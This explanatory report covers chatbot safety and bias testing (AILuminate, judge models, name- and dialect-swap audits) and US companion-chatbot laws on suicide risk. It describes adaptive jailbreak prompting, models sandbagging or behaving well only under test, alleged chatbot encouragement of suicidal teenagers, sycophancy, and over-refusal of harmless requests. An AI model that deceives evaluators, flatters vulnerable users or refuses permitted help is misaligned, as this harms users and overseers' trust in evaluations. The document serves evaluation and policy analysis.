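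## Chatbots tested with prepared prompts: harmful answers and unequal answers

Nobody can count a chatbot's harmful answers the way regulators count a robotaxi's crashes. The AI Incident Database, a public record kept by human editors, listed 362 incidents of all kinds in 2025, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the database favours English-language media and prominent cases. Testers therefore write prompts in advance, send them to a chatbot and grade the answers. To test for safety, they ask for things a chatbot should not provide and count how often it provides them. To test for discrimination, they make the same request twice, changing only a name or the dialect, and compare the answers.

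Outsiders can test a chatbot with prepared prompts without seeing its code or training data. For a long time, the difficulty was that everyone ran different tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

### What AILuminate tests

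AILuminate is an attempt at a common safety test. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association whose board includes people from universities and technology companies. According to MLCommons, the safety benchmark covers 12 hazards, and public results exist in English and French. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, divide the hazards into three groups:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
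| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, weapons of mass destruction and high-yield explosives |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Contextual | Sexual content, specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral) |

For most crimes, a chatbot may provide information but must not enable, encourage or endorse the act. It can write a scene in which one bank robber urges another to go through with a robbery, but it can't urge the user to rob a bank. It may repeat general knowledge that any search engine would supply, but must not assemble it into a plan of action.

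For specialised advice, graders check whether the answer contains a disclaimer, not whether the advice is correct. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine can pass if it adds "consult a doctor", while one that gives the correct opening hours for a polling station fails if it includes no disclaimer or link to an official source. Graders can apply this rule consistently without medical or legal training, but it does not measure whether the advice is harmful.

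### Writing and hiding the prompts

MLCommons hired three suppliers to write 24,000 new prompts in English. Half form a practice set for developers, and the other half form the official test, which stays secret. Each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard.

The prompts imitate two kinds of malicious or vulnerable users. The first asks for harmful material outright, while the second knows a little about chatbots' safeguards and gives an excuse for asking, such as being an AI safety researcher. The prompts don't imitate experts who study a chatbot's refusals and adapt their requests.

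Secrecy is meant to stop providers from training a model on the test questions, which would raise its grade without making it much safer. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve so it can replace some of the official prompts and look for signs that a model has learned the official prompts.

### Judge models and their errors

A full test produces 12,000 answers, too many for people to grade each time, so AILuminate uses judge models, AI models that grade another model's answers. To train some of the judges, MLCommons had three people label whether each answer in a sample broke the rules, and used the majority label. Others are general-purpose models with grading instructions. AILuminate combines the judges' verdicts so that no single developer's model determines the result.

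Each judge gives a probability that an answer is safe, and MLCommons uses the judge's uncertainty to adjust how cautious it is. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

entropy = −[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the probability of the verdict "safe". When *p* is 95 percent, the entropy is 0.20. At 55 percent it is 0.69, almost the maximum, and the verdict is little better than a guess.

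A judge can err by passing a harmful answer or by flagging an acceptable one. MLCommons designed its jury to make the first mistake rarely, and as a result it often makes the second. Ghosh and colleagues do not publish either error rate, but a hypothetical example shows why the second matters. Suppose 120 of a chatbot's 12,000 answers, or 1 percent, are violations. If the jury misses 5 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of the acceptable answers, it will flag 114 violations and 238 acceptable answers. The chatbot's measured failure rate is then 2.9 percent, nearly three times the true rate.

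False alarms matter most for the best chatbots. AILuminate's top grade, Excellent, allows at most 12 flagged answers in 12,000. If the jury wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 500, even a flawless chatbot would have about 24 flagged answers and miss the grade. No system had earned an Excellent in the English results, and the jury's false alarms may be part of the reason.

### Grades relative to other chatbots

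Every grade except Excellent depends on a comparison with other models. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. It then divides the chatbot's percentage of violating answers by the reference percentage.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a related test that adds attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards, gives the boundaries between grades as percentages. They imply a reference score of about 15.4 percent:

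| Grade | Rule | Violating answers at that reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference score | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 7.7–23.1% |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times | 23.1–46.3% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | Over 46.3% |

On this scale, a chatbot that gave unacceptable answers to one prompt in five would still be rated Good. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good as the "minimum acceptable level of safety" given the current state of the art. But comparing chatbots with each other shows only what providers can currently achieve, which doesn't settle what the public should accept. An advantage of the method is that the standard rises as open models improve.

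The comparison also reduces the effect of the judges' errors, but only partly. Ghosh and colleagues argue that it helps because the same jury overcounts the reference system's violations. However, false alarms still make good and bad chatbots look more alike. Suppose the reference system truly fails on 2 percent of prompts, twice the rate of the chatbot in the earlier example. The same jury would measure its rate as 3.9 percent. The ratio would be 0.76 instead of 0.5, and a chatbot that deserved a Very Good would get a Good.

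MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rated 15 systems in its published English results, with four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated Very Good and OpenAI's GPT-4o Good. OLMo, the system rated Poor, was an older model with less safety training that MLCommons had included as a control. Mistral Large was rated Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its outputs, so the grade for the model alone would have been too low for a service that used the filter.

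Later results name fewer systems. In a draft Chinese version, MLCommons graded 15 anonymous systems and rated three Very Good, ten Good and two Fair. In the jailbreak test, 35 of 39 anonymous systems got a lower grade under attack than under ordinary prompts.

### What a 0.1 percent failure rate means

AILuminate's prompts are all attempts to get something harmful, and most real requests are not, so a chatbot's failure rate on the test can't be applied to all the requests it receives. If a service answered a million requests a day and one in 100 resembled the test prompts, an Excellent chatbot that failed on 0.1 percent of those 10,000 requests would give about 10 violating answers a day. It would give 1,000 if it failed on 0.1 percent of all requests. A Very Good chatbot at the 7.7 percent boundary would give 770 violating answers to the same 10,000 requests.

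These totals weight all violations equally, so legal advice without a disclaimer counts as much as instructions for making nerve gas. A chatbot could also earn an overall Excellent even if all 12 of its permitted failures were on the 1,000 prompts about suicide and self-harm, a failure rate of 1.2 percent for that hazard. Its separate grade for the hazard would reveal the problem, but 1,000 prompts are too few to confirm an Excellent for a single hazard, because by the rule of three even a perfect score would not rule out a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent.

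### Changing only the name

AILuminate does not yet test for bias. An MLCommons working group is developing pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, including one based on the stereotype that ballet is for girls. Software compares how positive the two answers sound. This is a crude measure, since a chatbot could recommend ballet to every girl and football to every boy in equally positive language.

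In OpenAI's 2024 study of its own chatbot, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests from users with different names, which ChatGPT can learn from its stored memories. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers so that they did not have to read private conversations. The quality of the answers did not depend on the gender or race that a name suggested. GPT-4o flagged harmful stereotypes in about 0.1 percent of cases overall, and in up to about 1 percent for some kinds of task with older models. When asked for five simple projects for "ECE", an older model suggested early childhood education projects to Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to William.

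The judge agreed with human raters more than 90 percent of the time about gender stereotypes but less often about racial ones, so the results for race are less certain. A rate of 0.1 percent is not negligible for a service of ChatGPT's size.

Studies of résumé ranking have found bias in opposite directions. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had three language models match more than 500 résumés to job descriptions, varying only the names. The models favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of the tests and Black-associated names in 9 percent. They favoured women's names over men's in only 11 percent.

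By contrast, two studies from 2025 found that models favoured female candidates. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado asked 22 chat models to choose between a man and a woman for the same job, then swapped the names on the two CVs and asked again. The models chose the woman about 57 percent of the time. Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple prompts but not when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10 percent. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percent.

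These studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Wilson and Caliskan tested models that measure how similar two texts are, whereas the later studies tested chat models, which developers usually train further to avoid prejudice. That training may have overcorrected. A different result for the same résumé is disparate treatment, whichever group it favors. An employer cannot infer from any of these studies how its own tool behaves, so a standard would have to require tests of that tool with the employer's actual instructions.

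The design of a name-swap test also affects its result. The models Rozado tested chose the first candidate listed more than 60 percent of the time. This effect was larger than that of sex, so a tester who always listed the man first could have reported a bias in favour of men. A tester also has to repeat each prompt with the same name to learn how much the answers vary by chance. Name swaps can detect disparate treatment but not disparate impact.

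### Changing only the dialect

Everyone who writes to a customer-service chatbot uses some dialect, though most don't state their race. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tests whether Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, serves speakers of different dialects equally well.

Earlier researchers had given models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and the other a "translation" into standard American English. Harvey and colleagues found that the paid translators had also made the tweets more formal and often removed swear words. A model that responded badly to the originals might have been responding to the swearing rather than the dialect. The tweets also had little to do with what people ask a chatbot.

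The new method has five steps:

1. Choose a chatbot and a way to query it. Harvey and colleagues typed their questions into Amazon's app by hand.
2. Collect realistic questions. They used ones that Amazon had suggested or said its customers asked, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean.
3. Rewrite the questions in other dialects. Software based on linguists' records of English grammar produced versions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers also made versions without capital letters, without punctuation and with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts.
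4. Record the answers and define a good one. For a question about a product, Rufus had to point to the relevant text on the product's page.
5. Compare the quality of the answers across dialects.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard American English. Much of the problem came from leaving out the verb "to be", which is often omitted in African American and Singaporean English. When a question about a product included "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6 percent). When the question left it out, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases (69 percent).

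The rate of correct answers to prompts without "is" was 0.32 times the rate for prompts with it, an impact ratio far below four-fifths. No law sets such a limit for a shopping assistant, and dialect is only loosely connected to race or national origin. But the audit found a specific fault that Amazon could fix, which is more useful than an overall bias score.

The main weakness is that Harvey and colleagues used software to convert the questions into dialects. The software changed the grammar but little of the vocabulary, and it left many of the Chicano English questions identical to the originals. The researchers accept that their results show bias against text in African American English, not against Black Americans. They would prefer real speakers to write the questions, but that costs more than many outside auditors can afford.

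### Disagreement over harm and the cost of refusing

A test of harmful answers depends on someone's view of what is harmful. AILuminate's rules follow American norms, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consult the public. MLCommons also asked psychiatric specialists at Stanford to review answers about suicide and self-harm, because graders without that expertise might miss some dangerous ones.

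Testers can limit the disagreement by testing only for harms that nearly everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, did this in the safety index it launched in December 2026. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context. These omissions make the score easier to defend, but they exclude privacy and nondiscrimination, two of the three requirements that laws place on AI services.

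Another weakness of AILuminate is that a chatbot can pass by refusing everything. MLCommons acknowledges this but considers such a system an outlier. Milder over-refusal is a more realistic problem. For example, a chatbot that won't discuss overdoses also won't help a parent who wants to know how to store medicines safely.

Artificial Analysis addresses this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject. Its score combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives the first more weight. If refusals of harmful requests counted double, a cautious model that refuses 99 percent of harmful requests but answers only 60 percent of harmless ones would score 86. A model that refuses 95 percent and answers 97 percent would score 96. AILuminate would rank the cautious model higher. Choosing the weight requires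 a judgement about how many unhelpful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

Over-refusal may distort many safety benchmarks, because a provider might improve several scores at once just by making its model refuse more. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight of these benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context.

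### One question at a time, mostly in English

AILuminate sends one prompt and grades one answer, so it cannot detect harm that builds up over a conversation, as can happen with users in distress. It also does not test what happens when a determined user keeps trying. In a pilot study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that revised its prompts in response to a model's answers. The prompts' success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds. Techniques that worked on one model often failed on another, so a fixed list of prompts will miss many of each model's weaknesses.

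Most languages have no such test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English. Translating English prompts is a weak substitute for writing new ones, because insults and threats vary between cultures. For a Hindi version, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 2,000 new prompts about hate and sex-related crimes.

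A low failure rate in a less common language can also be misleading. When MLCommons tested models that interpret images, using prompts in English and ten other languages, some open models seemed safe only because they misunderstood the request. Such a model may become more dangerous as its language skills improve. Poor understanding also makes the service unequal. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a reasoning test when the questions were in a Slovenian regional dialect instead of standard Slovenian.

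### Leaked prompts, recognised tests and stale grades

MLCommons can't keep its prompts completely secret, because it must send them to the provider's computers to test an online chatbot. If the provider records them, they can end up in its training data, even by accident. MLCommons forbids tricks that raise the grade without improving safety and can permanently ban offenders.

Secrecy also makes the grades harder to challenge, because a provider never learns which official prompts its chatbot failed, and outsiders cannot check the prompts or the judges. This may be acceptable for a voluntary test, but a company facing a fine would want to see the evidence.

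Even a model that has never seen the prompts may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Prepared prompts make this easier because they are artificial. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for one form of this behaviour, called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. They used item response theory, a statistical method designed for exams. In a common version, the probability that a model handles a prompt correctly is:

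P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the prompt's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. A model that handles difficult prompts well but fails easy ones does not fit the formula and deserves a closer look. The method detected simple sandbagging, but it might not catch a model whose deliberate failures follow a plausible pattern. A model that behaves well only during tests is even harder to catch, since its answers would fit the pattern of a safe model.

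Frequent updates are a more ordinary problem, because MLCommons treats any change to the model, its system prompt or its filters as creating a different system, which the provider must describe as untested. A grade for a frequently updated chatbot may therefore last only days. The named English grades are all for models from 2024, so they don't apply to the chatbots people use now. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is more current because Gray Swan, a security company that also keeps its prompts private, tests each new release. In November 2026, it reported that single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7 percent of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

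Cheaper tests would be practical to repeat after every update. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten prompts, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to closely estimate its score on several full benchmarks, at 1 to 3 percent of the usual cost. Their method can also detect when a provider has replaced the model behind an online service without announcing it.

### The case for prepared prompts

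The best argument for these tests is that they can show that a chatbot's safeguards are inadequate. If a chatbot explains how to build a bomb when a user simply asks, no further evidence is needed. But MLCommons states that its benchmark has only "negative predictive power", so a good grade shows only that the test found no critical weakness. A regulator could therefore use such a test to keep the worst services off the market, without treating a pass as proof of safety.

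Standard prompts also let buyers compare services on the same questions, which they cannot do when each provider designs its own test and chooses which results to publish. Stanford HAI finds that nearly all leading developers report results on tests of ability, but they seldom report results on tests of safety or fairness. Tests for discrimination that change only one word between two requests give unusually clear evidence that the word caused any difference in the answers, and Harvey and colleagues needed only an Amazon account to run them.

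However, a comparison is incomplete if providers opt out. MLCommons lists models from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia that qualified for its benchmark but are missing from the results because the companies prohibit such testing or asked MLCommons to exclude the models.

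## Companion chatbots and users at risk of suicide

Companion chatbots reply in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user. Character.AI offers chatbots with customised personalities for this purpose, and people also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as companions. Roughly half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, and 11 percent use them daily, according to figures in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis written for California's legislature. Several lawsuits over teenagers' deaths describe conversations with these chatbots that continued for months, but tests that use prepared prompts usually check one answer at a time.

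### The lawsuits and the companies' replies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after developing a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. In the wrongful-death suit that followed, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claim. In May 2025 the judge rejected that defence and let the case continue under product liability law, which covers harm from defective products. The parties then settled, so the court never decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

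The family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in 2023, alleges that Character.AI's chatbots manipulated her emotions and encouraged her to isolate herself. A suit against OpenAI over the April 2025 death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him advice on methods. Another suit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a 23-year-old Texan during a four-hour conversation before his death.

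Character.AI has since announced a ban on users under 18, along with age checks and crisis resources. OpenAI announced that parents could link their accounts to their teenagers', turn off memory and chat history, and be notified if the system detects acute distress. In July 2026 the committee noted that free-speech arguments like Character.AI's were also being made in other pending cases.

A transcript can show that a chatbot's safeguards failed, but not what the user would have done without the chatbot. If half of all teenagers use companion chatbots, many teenagers who die by suicide will have used one, even if the chatbots don't affect the risk of suicide.

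### What the laws require

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. California's first such law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026 and covers users of all ages. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) reproduces its text.

California's second law, Senate Bill 1119, was signed on September 10, 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027, and protect users under 18. Colorado's HB 26-1263 takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table follows the final text of the California law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the official summary of the Colorado law in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence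 Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

| Law | Main clauses | Could an auditor test it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Say that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled | Yes, though judging who would be misled may take a user study |
| SB 243 | Publish and follow a protocol that prevents suicidal content and refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | Partly: test conversations can reveal failures, but the law sets no acceptable failure rate |
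| SB 243 | Report the number of crisis referrals each year, from July 2027 | Yes, from the company's logs |
| SB 243 | Measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods" | Not as written, because the law does not define them |
| SB 243 | Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Yes |
| Adam's Law | Determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections | Yes, by trying the age check on people of known age |
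| Adam's Law | Assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and reasonably reduce them | The documents, yes; what is reasonable, no |
| Adam's Law | If the operator finds a "credible and imminent" threat of suicide or self-harm, notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line | The response, yes; recognising the threat takes clinical judgement |
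| Adam's Law | By default, turn off push notifications and memory of earlier chats, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day | Yes, with test accounts |
| Adam's Law | Take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, simulating romance or flattering excessively | Partly: claims to be human are easy to spot, excessive flattery is not |
| Adam's Law | Do not sell children's data or use their chats to target advertising | Yes, with access to internal records |
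| Colorado | Estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods | The error rate, yes; whether it is low enough, no |
| Colorado | Do not reward known minors with points for using the chatbot | Yes |
| Colorado | Take "technically feasible" measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence for known minors | Failures, yes; feasibility is open to dispute |
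| Colorado | Follow a protocol for suicidal users and report on it each year | It depends on the measures the Attorney General chooses |
| Colorado | Do not present answers as equivalent to a licensed professional's services | Mostly, with test conversations and a review of advertising |

Compliance with the clauses that are easiest to test tends to be the weakest evidence that a child is safe. For example, an auditor can check the one-hour limit with a clock, but a chatbot that complies with it can still harm a child in ten minutes.

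SB 243 set rules for users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Adam's Law repeals those rules and does not delay their repeal, but the replacements start only in July 2027. This appears to leave six months in which neither set applies in California.

*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes Adam's Law as the only US law that requires operators of companion chatbots to document a comprehensive risk assessment for children and undergo independent child-safety audits. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the operator first releases a chatbot, if that is later. Further audits are due every two years and before any substantial modification that the operator's own assessment finds would increase the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until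 2032, regardless of how many children use their chatbots.

The audit evaluates the operator's process and has no failing score. The auditor reports whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes how the operator tested its safeguards. The public sees only a high-level summary, and the Attorney General can obtain the full report only for cause.

The act contains two versions of the audit clause. The shorter one applies if AB 1405, a separate law on AI audits, takes effect by January 1, 2027. California has enacted AB 1405 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), so the shorter version will probably apply. That version does not itself require auditors to describe their methods or certify their results under penalty of perjury.

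A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other behaviour. This outcome standard allowed no failures, and a chatbot that can produce almost any sentence is unlikely to meet it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2025 because it might have amounted to a total ban for minors.

### Detecting users at risk

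Before a chatbot can refer a suicidal user to a crisis line, the service has to recognise the risk. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well it does this. Sensitivity is the share of users at risk whom it flags, and specificity is the share of other users whom it does not flag.

Suppose a service has a million users in a week, of whom 1,000 are at risk, and its detection software has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent:

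| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 |

About eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms, because people who are not at risk far outnumber those who are. A false alarm matters little if the chatbot only displays a crisis line's number, but a good deal if the operator tells a parent.

SB 243's annual count of referrals could mislead readers in this situation. If each flag led to one referral, the operator would report 10,890 referrals. Raising the specificity to 99.9 percent would cut the count to about 1,900 without losing any referrals of users at risk, but a reader might conclude that the service had become less careful. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have required a count of the times a chatbot itself brought up suicide. That count would have measured the chatbot's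 own behaviour more directly.

Colorado may get better figures because its law lets the Attorney General require any measures needed to determine the "efficacy and reliability" of the safeguards, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have validated and tested for sensitivity and specificity, among other things. Its examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and one question from the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire.

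The definition sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. It also names tools that clinicians use to question a patient directly. Evidence that these tools work does not show that software can infer suicide risk from a conversation about school or sleep, which is a different task.

### Judging the response

Chatbots that recognise the danger also need to direct people to help, and they may often fail to do so. Healthier Colorado (2026), a group that supported the Colorado bill, cites a nationally representative study in *JAMA Network Open* of young Americans who had asked AI for mental health advice. More than 40 percent were never directed to professional help or crisis resources. Some of them may not have needed a referral, so the figure does not show how often chatbots failed.

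A chatbot can also give the right number for a crisis line and then agree that the user's situation is hopeless. The committee cites Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), which found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than answers from people recruited online. A single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. The study did not concern suicide, but the same tendency to agree could be dangerous for a user who believes that nobody cares.

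Long conversations make chatbots harder to test. If a chatbot handled 99 percent of messages well and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in 100 messages would be 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real errors are probably not independent. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány and colleagues, 2025), which the committee quotes, argues that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can reinforce each other's statements, so later replies may be worse than earlier ones. An auditor therefore needs whole simulated conversations, some lasting hours and others spread over weeks. Adam's Law partly recognises this problem by requiring an operator to have controls against the "degradation" of its safety measures before it turns on memory by default for users aged 16 and 17.

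Somebody must then grade the replies, and clinicians may disagree about what makes a reply good. Simple agreement rates can hide this disagreement. If two clinicians each approve 90 percent of replies at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A standard should require several clinicians to grade the same replies and report how far their agreement exceeds chance.

### Measuring harm outside the conversation

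A chatbot company may never learn that a user has died. Even with complete records, a chatbot's effect on suicide rates would be hard to measure. Suppose 10 in 100,000 teenagers die by suicide in a year, and using a certain chatbot raises the rate to 12. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase at the 5 percent significance level, researchers would have to follow about 4.3 million users and as many non-users for a year.

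The two groups would also differ from the start, because lonely or depressed teenagers may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. A higher death rate among users could therefore reflect that difference rather than any effect of the chatbot. Similarly, the committee cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's own data suggest roughly 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of a psychosis- or mania-related emergency. That figure indicates how many people a safeguard must serve, but it can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT has made ill.

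People also disagree about what chatbots should be compared with. A chatbot that misses one at-risk user in ten may look negligent compared with a trained helpline volunteer, but helpful compared with having nobody to talk to at two in the morning. The committee quotes research in which users value chatbots for comfort and constant availability, but also warns that chatbots may crowd out human relationships. A standard could use different baselines for different failures. Encouraging suicide is unacceptable whatever the alternative, but the pass mark for recognising subtle signs of danger could be based on how trained people perform on the same transcripts.

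### Watching conversations while keeping them private

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that operators may need to monitor conversations and keep sensitive information about mental health to detect suicidal thoughts. Software can monitor conversations without anyone reading them, but to measure its sensitivity, someone has to look for the cases it missed. In the example above, 100 of the 989,110 unflagged users were at risk, so clinicians who drew unflagged users at random would have to read the conversations of nearly 10,000 people to find one at risk. Simulated conversations, or real ones from volunteers, would intrude less on privacy but might not resemble those of users in danger.

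Under Adam's Law, memory between conversations is off by default, except for information needed to keep the child safe. If an operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. The June version would have deleted children's conversations within 48 hours by default, which would have protected ordinary secrets but could have destroyed evidence that a family or an auditor needed.

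Telling a parent that a child is at risk of suicide may save the child's life, but it may also expose the child to an abusive parent. The act therefore prohibits notifications that risk serious harm to the child, and lets the operator offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead. But the operator has to judge that risk from what the child tells the chatbot. The operator must also warn children with linked accounts that it may notify a parent, and some may stop confiding in the chatbot as a result. If alerts then fell, an auditor could not tell whether fewer children were in danger or more were hiding it.

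### Age checks

Rules for minors also require the service to know who is a minor. Under Adam's Law, an operator can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the children's protections, but the two-hour daily limit then also applies to adults who have not proved their age.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how the age checks will work. Under a separate California law, a phone or computer's operating system collects the user's age during account setup and gives each app only an age group (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). This reveals little about the user, but the age group can be wrong if a child uses a parent's device. For websites, the Attorney General's draft rules would allow operators to estimate age from a face, check government identification, or use cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor. Asking users to state their age would not be enough.

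An auditor can measure the errors of a facial age check, but somebody has to decide how to balance accepting minors against rejecting adults. Suppose the estimates follow a bell curve around the true age with a standard deviation of two years. With a cut-off of 18, the check would accept 31 percent of 17-year-olds as adults. Raising the cut-off to 21 would reduce that to about 2 percent, but 69 percent of 20-year-olds would have to prove their age in another way, perhaps by uploading an identity document. A stricter check can thus mean collecting more personal data about adults.

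Age limits also leave out adults in crisis. The Texan in the suit against OpenAI was 23, so Adam's Law would not have required extra protection for someone like him unless the operator applied it to everyone.

### Objections to the laws

Business groups told the committee that Adam's Law was vague, expensive and premature. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the standard of severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child" is nearly impossible to interpret because children differ so much in maturity and resilience. It also called the ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers subjective. Lawmakers kept the "reasonable child" standard and replaced the sycophancy ban with a ban on praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is not much easier to measure. They conceded more on enforcement, replacing yearly audits with audits every two years and dropping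 punitive damages. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm.

TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that nobody yet knew whether SB 243 worked and that outside audits do not necessarily make products safer than internal testing does. It also objected that fixed time limits do not suit a 17-year-old using a general-purpose assistant for schoolwork. Parents can change the limits, which partly answers this objection. Supporters replied that parents cannot keep up with every new control, so the defaults should be strict. Waiting for SB 243's first reports would reveal little about whether the law works, because they will count referrals without showing whether the referrals were necessary or helpful.

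In Colorado, the dispute is over the phrase "technically feasible". *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents say the phrase leaves too much to the technology companies. Healthier Colorado answers that it refers only to whether a system can do something, regardless of cost. On that reading the clause is strict, since a company can nearly always block more content if it is willing to refuse more harmless requests.

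Colorado's October draft kept the January 2027 start date, with a promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise is not binding, and asks for twelve months after the final rules appear. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

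Free speech is the most serious legal objection. Committee staff argue that AI output has weaker protection when no person chose the message, and that the bill mainly covers statements an adult could be held liable for making to a child. The liability argument is a good defence of the clause on encouraging self-harm, but it is less convincing for the clauses on flattery and emotional support, because adults may lawfully flatter children and invite them to share their troubles. The staff acknowledge that the law is still developing and that children have a right to information. The final act lets chatbots give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

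## The EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law: broad duties without agreed measures

The EU's AI Act and the AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 apply to many kinds of service, from exam scoring to lending, whereas California's Adam's Law applies to one. Lawmakers therefore worded the duties in the two broader laws generally enough to fit every kind of service covered. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which include privacy and nondiscrimination, and leaves most of the measures to standards bodies and providers. Colorado's law dealt mainly with discrimination and left the measures to companies. Lawmakers postponed the main duties in both laws before those duties took effect, and Colorado then replaced its law with a narrower one.

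### A credit score under the AI Act

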